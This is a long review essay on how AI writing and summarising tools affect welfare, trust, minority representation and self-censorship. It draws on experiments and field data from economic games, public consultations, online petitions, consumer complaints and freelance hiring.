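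In these games, ChatGPT decided for people how much money to offer, whether to trust and whether to cooperate, and added a short justification. It did not write or change messages between the players, so the results do not directly apply to a tool that only polishes what somebody has decided to say.

People were less generous and less trusting when they knew they faced the AI. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can accept or reject the whole deal. Offers to the AI were about 7% lower than offers to a human. In a game where both players gain by naming the same planet, 57% picked the most popular answer, Earth, when facing the AI, compared with 64% when facing a human. Dvorak and colleagues used people's decisions in all five games to simulate the average payoff, which fell 6%, from 5.06 to 4.74. Losses ranged from 3% in the prisoner's dilemma to 10%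 in the ultimatum game.

The loss came from how people responded to the AI. It persisted when participants could personalise ChatGPT by answering seven questions about themselves, such as whether they valued fairness or efficiency more.

Welfare did not fall when people didn't know whether they faced a human or the AI. The researchers' welfare index, which combines the decisions in all the games, was 0.69 when people knew they faced a human, 0.65 when they knew they faced AI and 0.71 when they couldn't tell. Participants expected others to delegate, so a belief that AI use was rare does not explain this result. They delegated 42% of decisions to ChatGPT when the other player would not know, and 38% when the other player would.

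The way the researchers asked for decisions may have widened the gap. People who knew about the AI made two decisions for each game, one in case they faced a human and one in case they faced ChatGPT, while those who couldn't tell made only one. Seeing the two questions side by side may have suggested that the answers ought to differ.

Labels on messages can also change how people respond. Copenhagen Business School's *AI labels reduce social media engagement* reports several studies in which people engaged less with posts labelled as AI-generated, even though the posts were identical. Engagement fell less when posts were labelled as enhanced by AI, and more when they were meant to create an emotional connection. That pattern matches Hancock and colleagues' expectation that people would object to AI more between romantic partners than in business.

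These results suggest that disclosing AI use has drawbacks, but they do not show that concealing it is better. A reader who engages less with a labelled condolence message may be responding sensibly to what the label reveals about the sender. Hiding AI use can also shift suspicion to people who write for themselves. In Møller and colleagues' experiment, this happened to one in seven members of the groups without AI. Dvorak and colleagues' players could not develop such suspicions, because they did not meet the same people repeatedly or learn from experience which ones had delegated.

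### What short, paid experiments can measure

Random assignment makes these experiments better than most other evidence at showing that a tool caused a change. It can also reveal effects that participants deny, such as the shift in their opinions. It is harder to tell whether the tools leave people better off, because most of the experiments measure only some of the gains and losses and use scales that can't be added together.

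In Agarwal and colleagues' study, AI saved Indian participants about 6.6 minutes over the four texts and Americans about 4.7, a real gain for people paid a fixed $2 for the session. But the leave emails didn't go to an actual boss, so there was no reader whose loss could offset that gain. In the gun conversations, the partner's rating rose by 4 points and the user spent some time choosing between suggestions, but we can't tell from the data how many seconds a point is worth. Researchers could find out by asking people what they would pay to have the assistant in a conversation, or to keep it out. The economic games avoid this problem by measuring outcomes in money, though they still leave out any discomfort people feel at dealing with a machine.

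Payment also changes who speaks. A person who would normally stay out of an argument about basic income may join one for $9.50. Møller and colleagues could therefore find that a tool made participation more even, but could hardly find that it drove people off a platform. Agarwal and colleagues required their writers to produce at least 50 words. To detect silencing, an experiment has to let people withhold their views and give them a reason to.

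The low stakes in these experiments can hide both harm and benefit. A job applicant would probably check an AI's sentence more carefully than someone writing about biryani for a study, which would limit distortion. But participants in these writing tasks did not need to stand out from other applicants, so the tasks could not reproduce the loss of signals in Cowgill and colleagues' model. All these studies also recruited people who could already take part in English, so they left out anyone who needs a translator to complain about a cold flat.

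These experiments also can't measure most effects that build up over time. A ten-minute discussion is too short for people to lose their writing skills or for a forum to slowly empty. Readers may grow more suspicious with experience, or they may get used to AI and stop caring. The experiments also used older models than people use now, which matters most for complaints that the text was generic. A newer model might write a more personal comment and still arouse suspicion if people object to the use of AI rather than to its prose.

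The number of people who have the tool matters too. Argyle and colleagues gave it to one person in a pair, and Møller and colleagues gave it to all five members of a group. Neither design shows how welfare changes as use spreads, which is part of welfare monotonicity. In Baumann and colleagues' poetry example, a little AI use raises welfare but a lot lowers it. An experiment that compared groups where nobody has AI with groups where everybody does would find the loss but miss the earlier gain, and one that gave AI to a single member of each group might find only the gain. To see how welfare changes across the full range of use, researchers would have to vary the number of users per group and measure outcomes as carefully for people without the tool as for people with it.

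## Tests of whether AI summaries keep minority views

In the experiments with writing tools, participants could read what the others had written. But an official who asks the public about a new policy may receive thousands of comments and read only an AI summary of them. The summary can leave out some views even though nobody decided to remove them.

Suppose 1,000 residents comment on plans for a housing block, and 20 of them point out that wheelchair users couldn't reach the bins. A 100-word summary that gave each point space in proportion to its supporters would spend two words on this one. An AI that tries to reflect as many comments as possible will probably use those words for rents or noise instead. Or it may merge the point into a phrase like "practical concerns about the design", which doesn't mention wheelchairs. Checking the summary for false statements wouldn't catch the problem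 in either case.

### How well summaries represent people

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people thought AI summaries reflected their opinions. The researchers collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions about subjects such as tipping, refugees and tariffs. Five AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, summarised batches of these opinions. The researchers then showed each of the 750 summaries to six new people, who wrote their own opinion before rating, from 1 to 5, how well the summary reflected it. They also rated how informative and balanced the summary was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it.

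The opinions the AI summarised did not include the raters' own, so a low rating could mean that nobody in the batch had made the rater's point, rather than that the AI had left it out. To test omission more directly, Zhu and colleagues trained a small model to predict the ratings, then applied it to opinions that the summarisers had received. Its predictions of how well people would feel represented correlated only at about 0.5 with their actual ratings, though general-purpose language models did worse.

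For a case study, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about US tariffs and one about how AI had changed people's lives. They also asked participants whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. With every summarising model and on both questions, people who answered yes got lower predicted ratings than everyone else. The gap was up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI, on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the original ratings, from 1 to 5, take up only half of that scale, these gaps equal up to about 0.6 points on tariffs and about 0.2 points on AI on the original scale.

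A trained model, not people, rated the summaries in the case study, and it might underrate how well they matched unusual opinions because its training data contained few like them. Some participants may also have been wrong about being in the minority, although that would tend to hide a gap rather than create one.

In a further test on all ten original questions, a program picked out the most unusual opinions. These scored 0.036 lower on average than the rest, compared with a gap of 0.001 between randomly chosen groups. Part of this gap is expected, because an opinion unlike the others will usually also be unlike a summary of the others. The gap was similar for all 18 models, from 0.031 to 0.040, even though they ranged from a tiny open model to GPT-5, so better models alone may not solve the problem.

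The researchers' own test does not support the abstract's further warning that the order of the comments biases summaries. When they gave two models 500 or 1,000 comments, representation fluctuated along the list without a consistent pattern, so there is no sign that people who comment late lose out. The researchers did not shuffle the comments and summarise them again, so a different order might still produce a different summary.

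### Canada's consultation on AI

Mahajan (2026), in *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, examined summaries that the Canadian government published after consulting the public on its national AI strategy. The consultation received more than 64,600 responses from 11,383 people. Officials processed them with several language models, and staff reviewed the work at several stages. Mahajan analysed two topics: education, with about 2,500 usable responses in English, and public trust, with about 2,750. Each topic had a six-sentence summary.

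Mahajan used embeddings to measure how similar each response was to the closest sentence in the summary. The average similarity was 0.51 for education and 0.53 for trust. Six randomly chosen responses, used in place of the summary, would have scored 0.57 and 0.58. This comparison somewhat favors the random responses, because responses share an informal style and a whole response can cover more than a summary sentence does.

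Mahajan counts people as excluded if their score is more than one standard deviation below the average. By this measure, 17% are excluded for education and 15% for trust, but about 16% of people fall that far below the average in any bell-shaped distribution, however good the summary is. Who the excluded people were is more informative. A program sorted the responses into groups by content, and an AI named most of the groups.

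| Topic | Group | People | Share excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Critique of educational technology | 173 | 79% |
| Education | Opposition to AI in society | 387 | 40% |
| Education | Scepticism towards AI in education | 304 | 1% |
| Education | Workforce skills | 335 | 0% |
| Trust | Distrust in technology and oversight | 193 | 88% |
| Trust | Trust through transparency and regulation | 251 | 50% |
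| Trust | Rejection of AI | 321 | 33% |
| Trust | Building public trust in AI | 503 | 0% |

Mahajan's conclusion that exclusion falls on dissenters is broadly right, but the summary covered nearly all the sceptics of AI in education, and half of a group that wanted transparency and regulation counted as excluded. The summaries may have kept doubts that a policy could address and omitted those that questioned the whole project, though this would not explain the transparency group. It is also unclear how much of the pattern is due to the AI, because staff reviewed its work and Mahajan had no entirely human-written summary for comparison.

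AI does better in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), which compares AI-written statements with press releases from six Swiss parties on 12 proposals that went to a popular vote. The AI statements generally covered more of the views within each party, as represented by simulated lawmakers. But parties usually present a united front in press releases, so it is easy to cover more views than a press release does.

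A summary can also keep a view but weaken it. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) examined 41,331 summaries of news articles. The summaries were mostly accurate but often toned down partisan stances and anger, and they weakened pro-Republican stances more often than anti-Republican ones. If AI does the same to public comments, a summary may weaken one side's views more than the other's even when it mentions both.

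### A mediator that asks for objections

One way to catch an omission is to let people criticise a draft. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested an AI mediator that does this. The mediator, named the Habermas Machine after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, is designed to write a statement that a small group can endorse.

1. Each member, usually one of five, privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
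2. A language model drafts many possible group statements. Another model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule picks a winner. The machine repeats this to produce several statements.
3. The members rank these statements, and the same voting rule picks one.
4. Each member privately writes a critique of it.
5. The machine uses the critiques to write new statements. The members rank these too, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

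To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. They trained the mediators and promised them a bonus for writing popular statements. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human mediator's 44%. The machine wrote longer statements, but members agreed with them more even after the researchers adjusted for length. The human mediators were not professionals and received no critiques.

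This preference is not evidence that the machine treats minorities better than a person would. A separate panel of 155 people found the machine's statements clearer than a person's and better at capturing the majority's view, but saw no clear difference in whether the statements included the minority's view or summarised the opinions fairly. The article's opening summary nevertheless lists perceived fairness among the machine's advantages.

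The evidence on critiques is more encouraging. Members preferred the revised statement to the original about two-thirds of the time. This might have been only because they had put more work into it, so the researchers ran another 50 groups in which everyone wrote critiques but the machine saw them for only some of the statements. Members ranked the statements revised with their critiques higher than those revised without them.

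Tessler and colleagues also measured where each statement fell between the majority's and the minority's opinions. On average, 29% of members were in the minority. The original statements gave the minority's opinions a weight of 0.29, matching that share, and the revised ones gave them 0.36. This shows that the minority's critiques shifted the overall position, but not that any particular argument survived.

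Members' own opinions still moved towards the majority more often than away from it. When a group disagreed at the start, the majority grew in 29–32% of rounds and the minority in 20–26%. Members wrote in private, so social pressure is a less likely explanation than it would be in a meeting.

### Giving minorities a guarantee

The minority's extra weight is an average, so some minorities may have had no influence. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) object in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* that the mediator's voting rule lets a slim majority override everyone else. For example, the AI might draft 99 neutral statements, which members see as interchangeable, and one that insults a minority. The insulting statement would win if a slim majority preferred it.

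Chooi and colleagues would instead give each group a veto in proportion to its size. A group with 30% of the members could block a statement if all of them preferred at least 70% of the possible statements to it. In tests with voters simulated by ChatGPT, common voting rules, including the mediator's, sometimes picked statements that fell well short of this standard. The veto helps a minority avoid the statements it dislikes most but doesn't ensure that the minority's own view appears.

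A minority can be better represented if the group does not have to agree on a single statement. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues use AI to turn many opinions into a short list of statements, with a guarantee of proportional representation. Suppose n people get a list of k statements, and each person is matched to one of them, in groups as equal in size as possible. The list fails if, for some rating θ, at least n/k people would all rate one other statement θ or higher and their own matched statements below θ.

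With ten tenants and two statements, n/k is 5. Suppose five tenants would give 9 out of 10 to a statement about repairing the lift, and the other five would give 9 to one about cutting the service charge. All ten would give 6 to "the building should be better run". A list with that bland statement twice fails the test, because five tenants would all rate the lift statement higher. A list with one statement about the lift and one about the service charge passes.

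If only four tenants care about the lift, the guarantee no longer covers them. Adding a third statement lowers n/k to about 3.3, so four tenants are then a large enough group.

The guarantee requires only that one of the five lift tenants get a statement they rate 9 or higher. Fish and colleagues' procedure does better in this example. It looks for the statement that some five tenants would rate most highly, assigns it to those five, and repeats the process for the rest, so all ten get a statement they rate 9.

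The proof assumes that the AI writes the best possible statements and predicts everyone's ratings correctly. If the AI misjudges unusual opinions, the guarantee may fail for the people who hold them, who need it most.

Fish and colleagues collected opinions from 100 Americans on how far chatbots should adapt to their users, and condensed them into five statements. They then matched another 100 people to the statements, and 93 said that theirs captured their opinion "mostly" or "perfectly". The method's guarantee covers only groups of 20 or more, so the other seven could all have held views too rare to qualify.

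*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) points out that a proportional list can also contain redundant opinions. *Generative Social Choice* (2025), a follow-up to the paper of the same name, limits the total length of the list. Its lists often included several statements that covered similar opinions. Short statements tended to be selected because they matched the few main points of a small, like-minded group.

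### When dissent gets through but carries little weight

A group may hear a minority view and still ignore it. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* reports this result from a test of an AI that passes on a dissenter's points as its own. The test put 96 Koreans into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". Their instructions led the seniors to prefer a safe choice and the junior a bold one, and the seniors would decide whether the junior deserved a bonus.

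Each group had one discussion without AI and one with it. In half of the groups, the AI only made its own counterarguments. In the other half, it also relayed the junior's messages, without revealing which points came from the junior. The juniors gave these average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Junior's experience | No AI | AI argues | AI argues and relays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
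| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfied with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The relay made juniors feel less safe, although it was meant to protect them. Several said the group overlooked the points they had sent through the AI. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." The AI's own counterarguments seem to have helped because they made the junior stand out less as the only person who disagreed.

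Neither version changed the outcome much, since the final decisions followed the seniors' preferences about 80% of the time. The researchers report that the relay increased participation, but juniors sent no more messages than before. They wrote about 23% more text, though that increase was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Only 12 juniors used each version, and they defended opinions the researchers had assigned them, so people defending their own views might respond differently.

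### Which design choices matter

For small groups, the number of statements may matter more than the quality of the AI. If each sentence in Canada's education summary counted as a statement, Fish and colleagues' guarantee would cover only groups of 416 or more. To cover the 173 critics of educational technology, the list would need at least 15 statements, even if all the critics agreed on a single statement. The same is true for the 193 people in the trust consultation who distrusted technology and its oversight. An official could still easily read a list of 15 statements.

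Giving people a chance to object takes more of their time. A round with the Habermas Machine lasts about 15 minutes per question, so one round with everyone in the Canadian consultation would take about 2,800 hours of participants' time. Tessler and colleagues tested groups of no more than five people. In a group of thousands, one person's critique might have little effect on the statement.

An easier safeguard is to show people what happened to their comments. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a recurring argument that endorsement is not enough and people must also be able to trace and contest how a system represents them. For example, a consultation website could link each sentence of a summary to the comments behind it and list the comments without a link. An official could then find the complaint about wheelchairs even if the summary left it out.

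### Why a fair summary may not raise welfare

Proportional rules are based on how many people share a view, but welfare also depends on how much each person stands to gain or lose. In the tenants' building, a list of two statements could meet the guarantee even if both were about dripping taps, because the two cold households have fewer than the five people needed. The tenants would benefit more if the landlord heard about the heating first.

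Tests also have to compare an omission with what an official would have learned without AI. An official who reads 50 randomly chosen comments out of the 1,000 on the housing block has about a 64% chance of seeing at least one of the 20 about wheelchairs. For the residents who wrote those 20, an AI summary that leaves them out is worse than this random reading, and one that includes them is better. Mahajan's comparison with six random responses is similar, though an official would probably read more than six.

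People's approval of a summary does not measure welfare either. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues that the Habermas Machine's high ratings can't show whether people reasoned their way to common ground or the AI found a wording that everyone could accept. In another experiment by Tessler and colleagues, people read one another's opinions without a mediator, and their views did not converge. This partly answers the objection by showing that the machine did more than expose people to other views, but a group can also converge on a mistake. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, add that people may prefer validation to being challenged, so a tool that satisfies them may make their discussion worse.

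Whether anyone benefits also depends on what the official does next. If the official reads about the wheelchairs but doesn't move the bins, the 20 residents still can't reach them, even though the summary represented the residents fairly.

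## Data from petitions, hiring and published writing

Online platforms often record how readers respond to a message, such as whether they sign a petition, hire an applicant or refund a customer. These records cover millions of messages with real stakes, but nobody assigned the AI to users at random, so researchers need another way to separate its effect from differences between users and from other changes over time.

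One solution is to find a tool with a known launch date and a group that did not get it. Suppose a writing tool launches in one country, and the share of petitions there that succeed falls from 40% to 37%. In a second country without the tool, the share falls from 38% to 36% over the same months. The estimated effect of the tool is the difference between the two changes, a fall of 1 percentage point. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that without the tool, the success rate would have changed by the same amount in both countries, which is more plausible if the two rates followed similar trends before the launch.

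### Words that AI favours in the news

Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, compared words instead of countries because ChatGPT reached most of the world at about the same time. Juzek gave GPT-4.1 mini the first halves of up to 100,000 news sentences per language, from 2020 and 2021, and compared its endings with the journalists' own. In English, the verb "emphasize" appeared near the start of 5,180 of the AI's endings and 16 of the journalists'.

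For each language, Juzek took the 20 words that the AI overused most and counted them in news from before and after ChatGPT's release. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, these words became 15.1% more common on average, while words that the AI and the journalists had used equally often became 4.5% less common. The overused words became more common in 26 languages and less common in the other eight. They rose by 26% in English and 71% in German.

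The main rival explanation is a change in the mix of news sources. Juzek could not see which outlet each sentence came from, and a collection with more business news would probably use "innovative" more often even without AI. Use of the words fell by about 30% in Japanese and 33% in Persian, which suggests that something other than AI can change the counts substantially. Some of the words had also been slowly becoming more common before 2022. The average increase shrinks to 9.9% if the list for each language includes 50 words instead of 20.

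The study measures only text, so it can't separate articles written with an AI's help from articles by journalists who had picked up its vocabulary. Verbs meaning "emphasise" were among the words the AI favoured in 24 of the 34 languages, but Juzek notes that this doesn't mean the languages are becoming more alike overall. Readers may lose very little when an article reports that a minister "emphasised" something rather than "said" it.

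### An AI tool for writing petitions

Change.org is a website where people start petitions for others to sign and comment on. In 2023, it added a tool that uses an OpenAI model to draft a petition from a short description of the cause. All users in the United States, Britain and Canada had access from 2 October, but Australians didn't get it until late December. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) estimates the tool's effects using the eleven weeks up to 15 December, with Australia as the comparison group. It leaves out the previous six months, when Change.org was testing the tool on some users.

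The researchers compared everyone who had access to the tool with everyone who didn't, so their estimates do not depend on who chose to use it. The text of the petitions changed a great deal, and a program the researchers built to recognise the tool's drafts classified more than half of the petitions written with access to it as AI-drafted.

| Measure | Before the tool | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
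| Median length | 110 words | +54 words |
| Median reading level | US grade 8 | +1.5 grades |
| Variety of words within a petition (0 to 1) | 0.80 | +0.05 |
| Average similarity between petitions (−1 to 1) | 0.24 | +0.06 |

Individual petitions used a more varied vocabulary, but petitions became more similar to one another. The most frequent verbs in titles had been short ones such as "stop" and "let", but "implement" and "establish" became more common. Independent raters scored petitions written with access to the tool about 0.9 standard deviations higher on writing quality and persuasiveness.

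Petitions did not become more successful. The main measure of success was whether a petition got at least one comment within 30 days, which most petitions do not. The share that got a comment fell by an estimated 2.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval from −6.4 to +1.3). The tool may therefore have had no effect or done some harm, but a large benefit is unlikely. The share of petitions that reached ten signatures did not improve either.

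Corpus and colleagues suggest three reasons. The tool may have improved the prose without adding the local knowledge that makes a cause convincing. Readers may have suspected AI, although Change.org did not tell them it was used. Petition starters may have felt less attached to text they hadn't really written, and so shared their petitions less. The third reason could matter a lot, because petitions get most of their support through social media, news coverage and friends.

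The result is also compatible with gains for some individual writers. If supporters have limited time, a more persuasive petition may win signatures that would have gone to another, leaving the average unchanged. As with the long letters in the tenants' building, a tool can help someone who adopts it alone but be of little use once everyone has it.

The number of people writing petitions did not clearly change. The researchers could not compare countries for this measure because participation had followed different trends before the launch, so they forecast it from earlier data instead. They estimated that there were 354 fewer writers than forecast, with a plausible range from 2,167 fewer to 1,263 more. This is no sign that the tool silenced people or drew in new ones, but the total could have stayed stable even if some people left and others joined.

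Corpus and colleagues also followed 4,611 people who wrote at least two petitions. Among those who gained access between the two, 40.5% of first petitions and 35.7% of second ones got a comment within 30 days, a 25% drop in the odds. The odds also dropped by 17% for people who had no access either time, and the difference between the two drops could easily be due to chance, but the researchers treat the 25% drop as further evidence that AI did not help.

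Australia's national referendum on 14 October 2023 could also have distorted the comparison between countries by changing what Australians petitioned about and how many people responded. However, the results were similar for petitions on non-civic topics and with a comparison group that also drew on New Zealand and India. Australians could use ChatGPT throughout, so the study estimates the effect of a built-in tool, not of AI writing in general.

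The study measures text and behaviour but not welfare. A writer is better off if a petition does as well as before and takes five minutes to write instead of an hour. Each reader of a typical petition has about 54 more words to read, which takes perhaps 13 seconds. The researchers measured neither effect. They report that by early 2026, some visitors to the home page could no longer start without AI. Those users had lost the free choice that the benchmark argument relies on.

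### Complaints about banks and lenders

Unlike a petition writer, someone who complains to a company already has a reader. Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, studied 1.1 million complaints that Americans made to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, between 2015 and March 2024. Their results are strong evidence that AI can help people get what they ask for.

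A detection program attributed almost no complaints to AI before ChatGPT's release and 9.8% by March 2024. After the release, companies gave some relief, such as a refund or a corrected record, for 49.3% of complaints that were very likely written by AI and 39.9% of those very likely written by humans. But people who use AI may have stronger cases or be more persistent.

To deal with this, Shin and colleagues looked up, for each writer's zip code, the share of homes with internet access and the share of residents who speak a language other than English at home. People were more likely to use AI where either share was higher. If these shares affect relief only through AI use, researchers can use them to separate the effect of AI from the effect of who chooses it. Economists call such measures instrumental variables. The researchers also adjusted for the complaint's topic and content and for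 local income and education. They estimate that AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 4.9 to 8.9.

The key assumption passed one test. Before ChatGPT existed, neither fact predicted who got relief, which suggests that companies were not treating these areas differently for other reasons. But both facts predict AI use only weakly. For example, the odds of using AI would be only about 35% higher in an area where everybody speaks another language at home than in one where nobody does. Such weak predictors could hardly produce so precise an estimate by themselves, so the 6.9-point figure probably comes largely from the direct comparison between AI and human complaints, and from the form of the equations.

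Three experiments with 1,010 people provide separate support. Shin and colleagues had ChatGPT edit real complaints to make them clearer, more coherent or more professional without changing the facts. Participants saw a mix of original and edited complaints and rated how likely they would be to offer compensation, from 1 to 7. Editing raised the ratings by 0.31 points in the first experiment, by 0.32 in the second, whose participants had worked in finance, and by 0.17 in the third, where both versions were about the same length.

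In a pilot study, complaints that had actually won money scored 0.53 points higher than those that had not. The effects of editing were about a third to three-fifths as large. However, the participants were not spending a company's money and might have been less generous if they had been.

### Do second-language writers gain most?

AI use in complaints first grew fastest in areas where more people speak a language other than English at home, and by 2024 it had spread fairly evenly. This is consistent with people using AI to overcome a language barrier. But the data describe areas, not individual writers, and many people who speak Spanish or Chinese at home write English well.

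Shin and colleagues call AI an "equalizer" because their model suggests that the people who used it would otherwise have been less likely to get relief. This is evidence about who uses AI, but it doesn't show that these people gain more from it than others do, and the study does not report a separate effect on relief for second-language writers. Juzek cites a study of scientific papers in which AI-favoured words spread more among authors at universities in non-English-speaking countries. This also shows greater use but not greater benefit.

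Cui and colleagues cite research by Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, who found that an older kind of tool, which mainly corrected spelling and grammar, helped jobseekers in an online job market get work without making employers less satisfied. Correcting errors may make an application easier to read without hiding much that employers need to know.

### Why more relief is not the same as more welfare

The complaints study measures what companies decided, which is a closer measure of welfare than a count of words or comments. But a refund is mostly a transfer, since the customer gains what the company loses. It can raise welfare, for example if the customer needs the money more than the company does or if it makes companies more careful. If AI wins refunds for people with bad claims, honest customers may eventually pay for them through higher fees.

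AI use could also hurt complainants who don't use it. Suppose companies grant a fixed number of refunds, 10% of complaints use AI, and those complaints succeed 6.9 percentage points more often than the rest. AI would then have raised its users' chances by 6.2 points and lowered everyone else's by 0.7, a loss small enough to be hard to notice. The study doesn't show that refunds are fixed, but comparing the two groups can't rule it out. Shin and colleagues suggest that regulators check whether companies treat complaints with similar facts alike, regardless of how polished the writing is.

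The gain may also shrink as companies get used to polished complaints. The public data do not identify who handled each complaint, so the researchers could not track how handlers' beliefs changed. But the estimate also leaves out a potentially large benefit to people who would never have complained without AI, since those who get a refund because of it gain much more than 6.9 percentage points.

### Tailored job applications before and after AI

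Employers have a reason to adjust to polished messages because bad hires hurt them. Galdin and Silbert studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 small coding jobs on Freelancer.com from January 2021 to July 2024. Workers on the site send a short proposal and name a price, which for these jobs was between $30 and $250. In April 2023, the site added its own AI tool for writing proposals.

To measure tailoring, the researchers had a language model score each proposal from 0 to 2 on nine questions. Five questions, which counted double, asked whether the proposal engaged with the specific job, for example by showing that its writer had read the details. The other four covered general qualities such as clear English. If a worker had copied more than 96% of a proposal from an earlier one, the first five scores became zero. Total scores ranged from 0 to 18, and the average was 5.2 before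 ChatGPT and 11.9 for later proposals written with the site's tool.

Before ChatGPT, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by about $26. By mid-2024, the same difference in tailoring was worth about $15, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the person hired would finish the job with a five-star rating. Workers who spent longer on a proposal usually produced a more tailored one before AI, but a less tailored one when they used the site's tool.

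This comparison over time has no group that AI did not reach, so other changes could have contributed. The average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63, and employers may have read each one less carefully. Job advertisements also got longer, perhaps because employers were using AI too. But the value of tailoring began to fall soon after ChatGPT's release and fell further after the site launched its tool, which fits the signalling explanation.

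### What the lost signal costs

Of these researchers, only Galdin and Silbert estimated social welfare, and they did so with a model of the market rather than by measuring welfare before and after AI. Using only data from before ChatGPT, they estimated each worker's ability, the lowest pay each would accept, and how much employers valued ability. They then simulated the same market with proposals that take no effort to write and reveal nothing about the worker.

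Able workers lose most when they also need higher pay. Hiring falls by an average of 19% among the most able fifth of workers, and by 24% among those who are also in the fifth needing the highest pay. A good proposal used to justify their higher price. Reviews and other visible facts can't replace it, because they account for only about 3% of the differences in ability that proposals used to reveal.

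| Outcome | Change without informative proposals |
|---|---|
| Average pay for a job | −5% |
| Share of jobs filled | −1.5% |
| Workers' surplus | −4% |
| Employers' surplus | Up by less than 1% |
| Total surplus | −1% |

Surplus is what people gain from the market minus their costs. Employers hire less able workers but also pay less, and these effects roughly cancel out. The workers' loss already accounts for the time they save on writing. Total surplus falls by only 1%, so most of the effect is a transfer from able workers to less able ones, and from workers to employers.

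Some assumptions exaggerate the loss. Real proposals did not become worthless to employers, who still gave some weight to tailoring in 2024. The simulation also excludes new ways of judging workers, such as longer interviews or paid trials, and any improvement AI makes to the work itself.

The simulation may also understate the loss because it keeps the number of applications fixed, when that number more than doubled in reality. This gave employers more proposals to sort through. It also raised the combined time workers spent applying for each job, from about 43 minutes before ChatGPT (29 applications averaging 1.5 minutes each) to about 68 minutes afterward (63 applications averaging about 1.1 minutes each). AI may not have caused the whole increase.

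### What happened when the tool arrived

Cui and colleagues studied the launch of the same tool, using 5.8 million applications for programming and marketing jobs from January to September 2023. Only workers with certain paid memberships could use it, so the others provided a comparison group. Using the tool made cover letters 1.3 standard deviations more tailored, measured by the keywords they shared with the job advertisement. Workers whose earlier letters were least tailored improved the most, which made it harder for better writers to stand out.

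Access to the tool seemed to raise a worker's chance of hearing back from an employer by about 5%, but this result depends on the two groups having followed very similar trends. The change in employers' behaviour is clearer, as the link between tailoring and hearing back weakened by 52% overall, by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for the rest. Other people's use of AI therefore reduced the benefit to workers of tailoring their own letters. Some of these workers may have used ChatGPT instead, and the release of GPT-4 a month before the tool's launch could explain part of the change.

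Across the whole market, employers interviewed and hired for about the same share of jobs, workers completed about as many jobs, and winning bids stayed stable. In the simulation, by contrast, average pay fell by 5%. The two results are easier to reconcile because workers used the site's tool for only 17% of applications and employers could rely more on past reviews. Cui and colleagues describe their evidence on welfare as preliminary, and their totals do not show how able the people hired were. If AI mainly changes who gets each job, as in the simulation, able newcomers could be hired less often even though the number of jobs filled stays the same.

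## Surveys and experiments on self-censorship

The petition and hiring data record only what people sent, so they leave out anyone who opened the petition page, disliked the idea of an AI draft and closed the tab. To find out whether people speak less because an AI rewrites or filters their messages, researchers need a way to observe what people hold back.

### Why silence is hard to measure

Nobody can observe what people would have said without the AI, so a silencing effect is hard to prove. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) describes a long dispute over this problem in American law. Courts have dismissed claims that surveillance deters speech because they found them too speculative. The legal scholar Daniel Solove noted that if courts took people's word for it, anyone could claim to have been deterred, but better evidence will often be impossible to produce.

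Suppose a residents' forum announces that an AI will soften every post. A researcher could ask tenants whether they now post less, but some will misremember, and others will blame the AI when they post less for another reason. Recording the drafts that tenants type and then delete would give more direct evidence of the decision not to post, but it would miss anyone who never started typing and include a tenant who deleted a complaint because the lift had started working again. Counting posts before and after the announcement would capture everyone who went quiet, but that would also include people who had moved away.

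### Surveillance and Wikipedia readers

Penney's study is an early model for measuring a chilling effect through changes in activity. In June 2013, news reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden revealed how widely the US government monitored the internet. Penney tested whether people then avoided Wikipedia articles that might make them look suspicious. The study covers 48 articles that match terrorism keywords on a government list, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". These articles received 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014.

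To check that the topics were sensitive, Penney had 415 internet users rate them from 1 to 5. When asked how likely people would be to avoid a topic if they knew the government was watching, the users gave an average rating of 2.62. That was higher than their other ratings but below the scale's midpoint of 3.

Penney then fitted one straight line to the monthly views before the revelations and another to those after:

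views in month t = β₀ + β₁t + β₂(after June 2013) + β₃(months since June 2013) + error

Here β₁ is the earlier trend, β₂ is the sudden jump or drop in June 2013, and β₃ is the change in trend afterwards. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) reports that views dropped immediately by over 30%. Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* reports a drop of about 20% without the article on Hamas, an outlier. The Signpost also notes that the data include only desktop views, and readers were gradually moving to phones. That shift could explain a slow decline better than a sudden drop.

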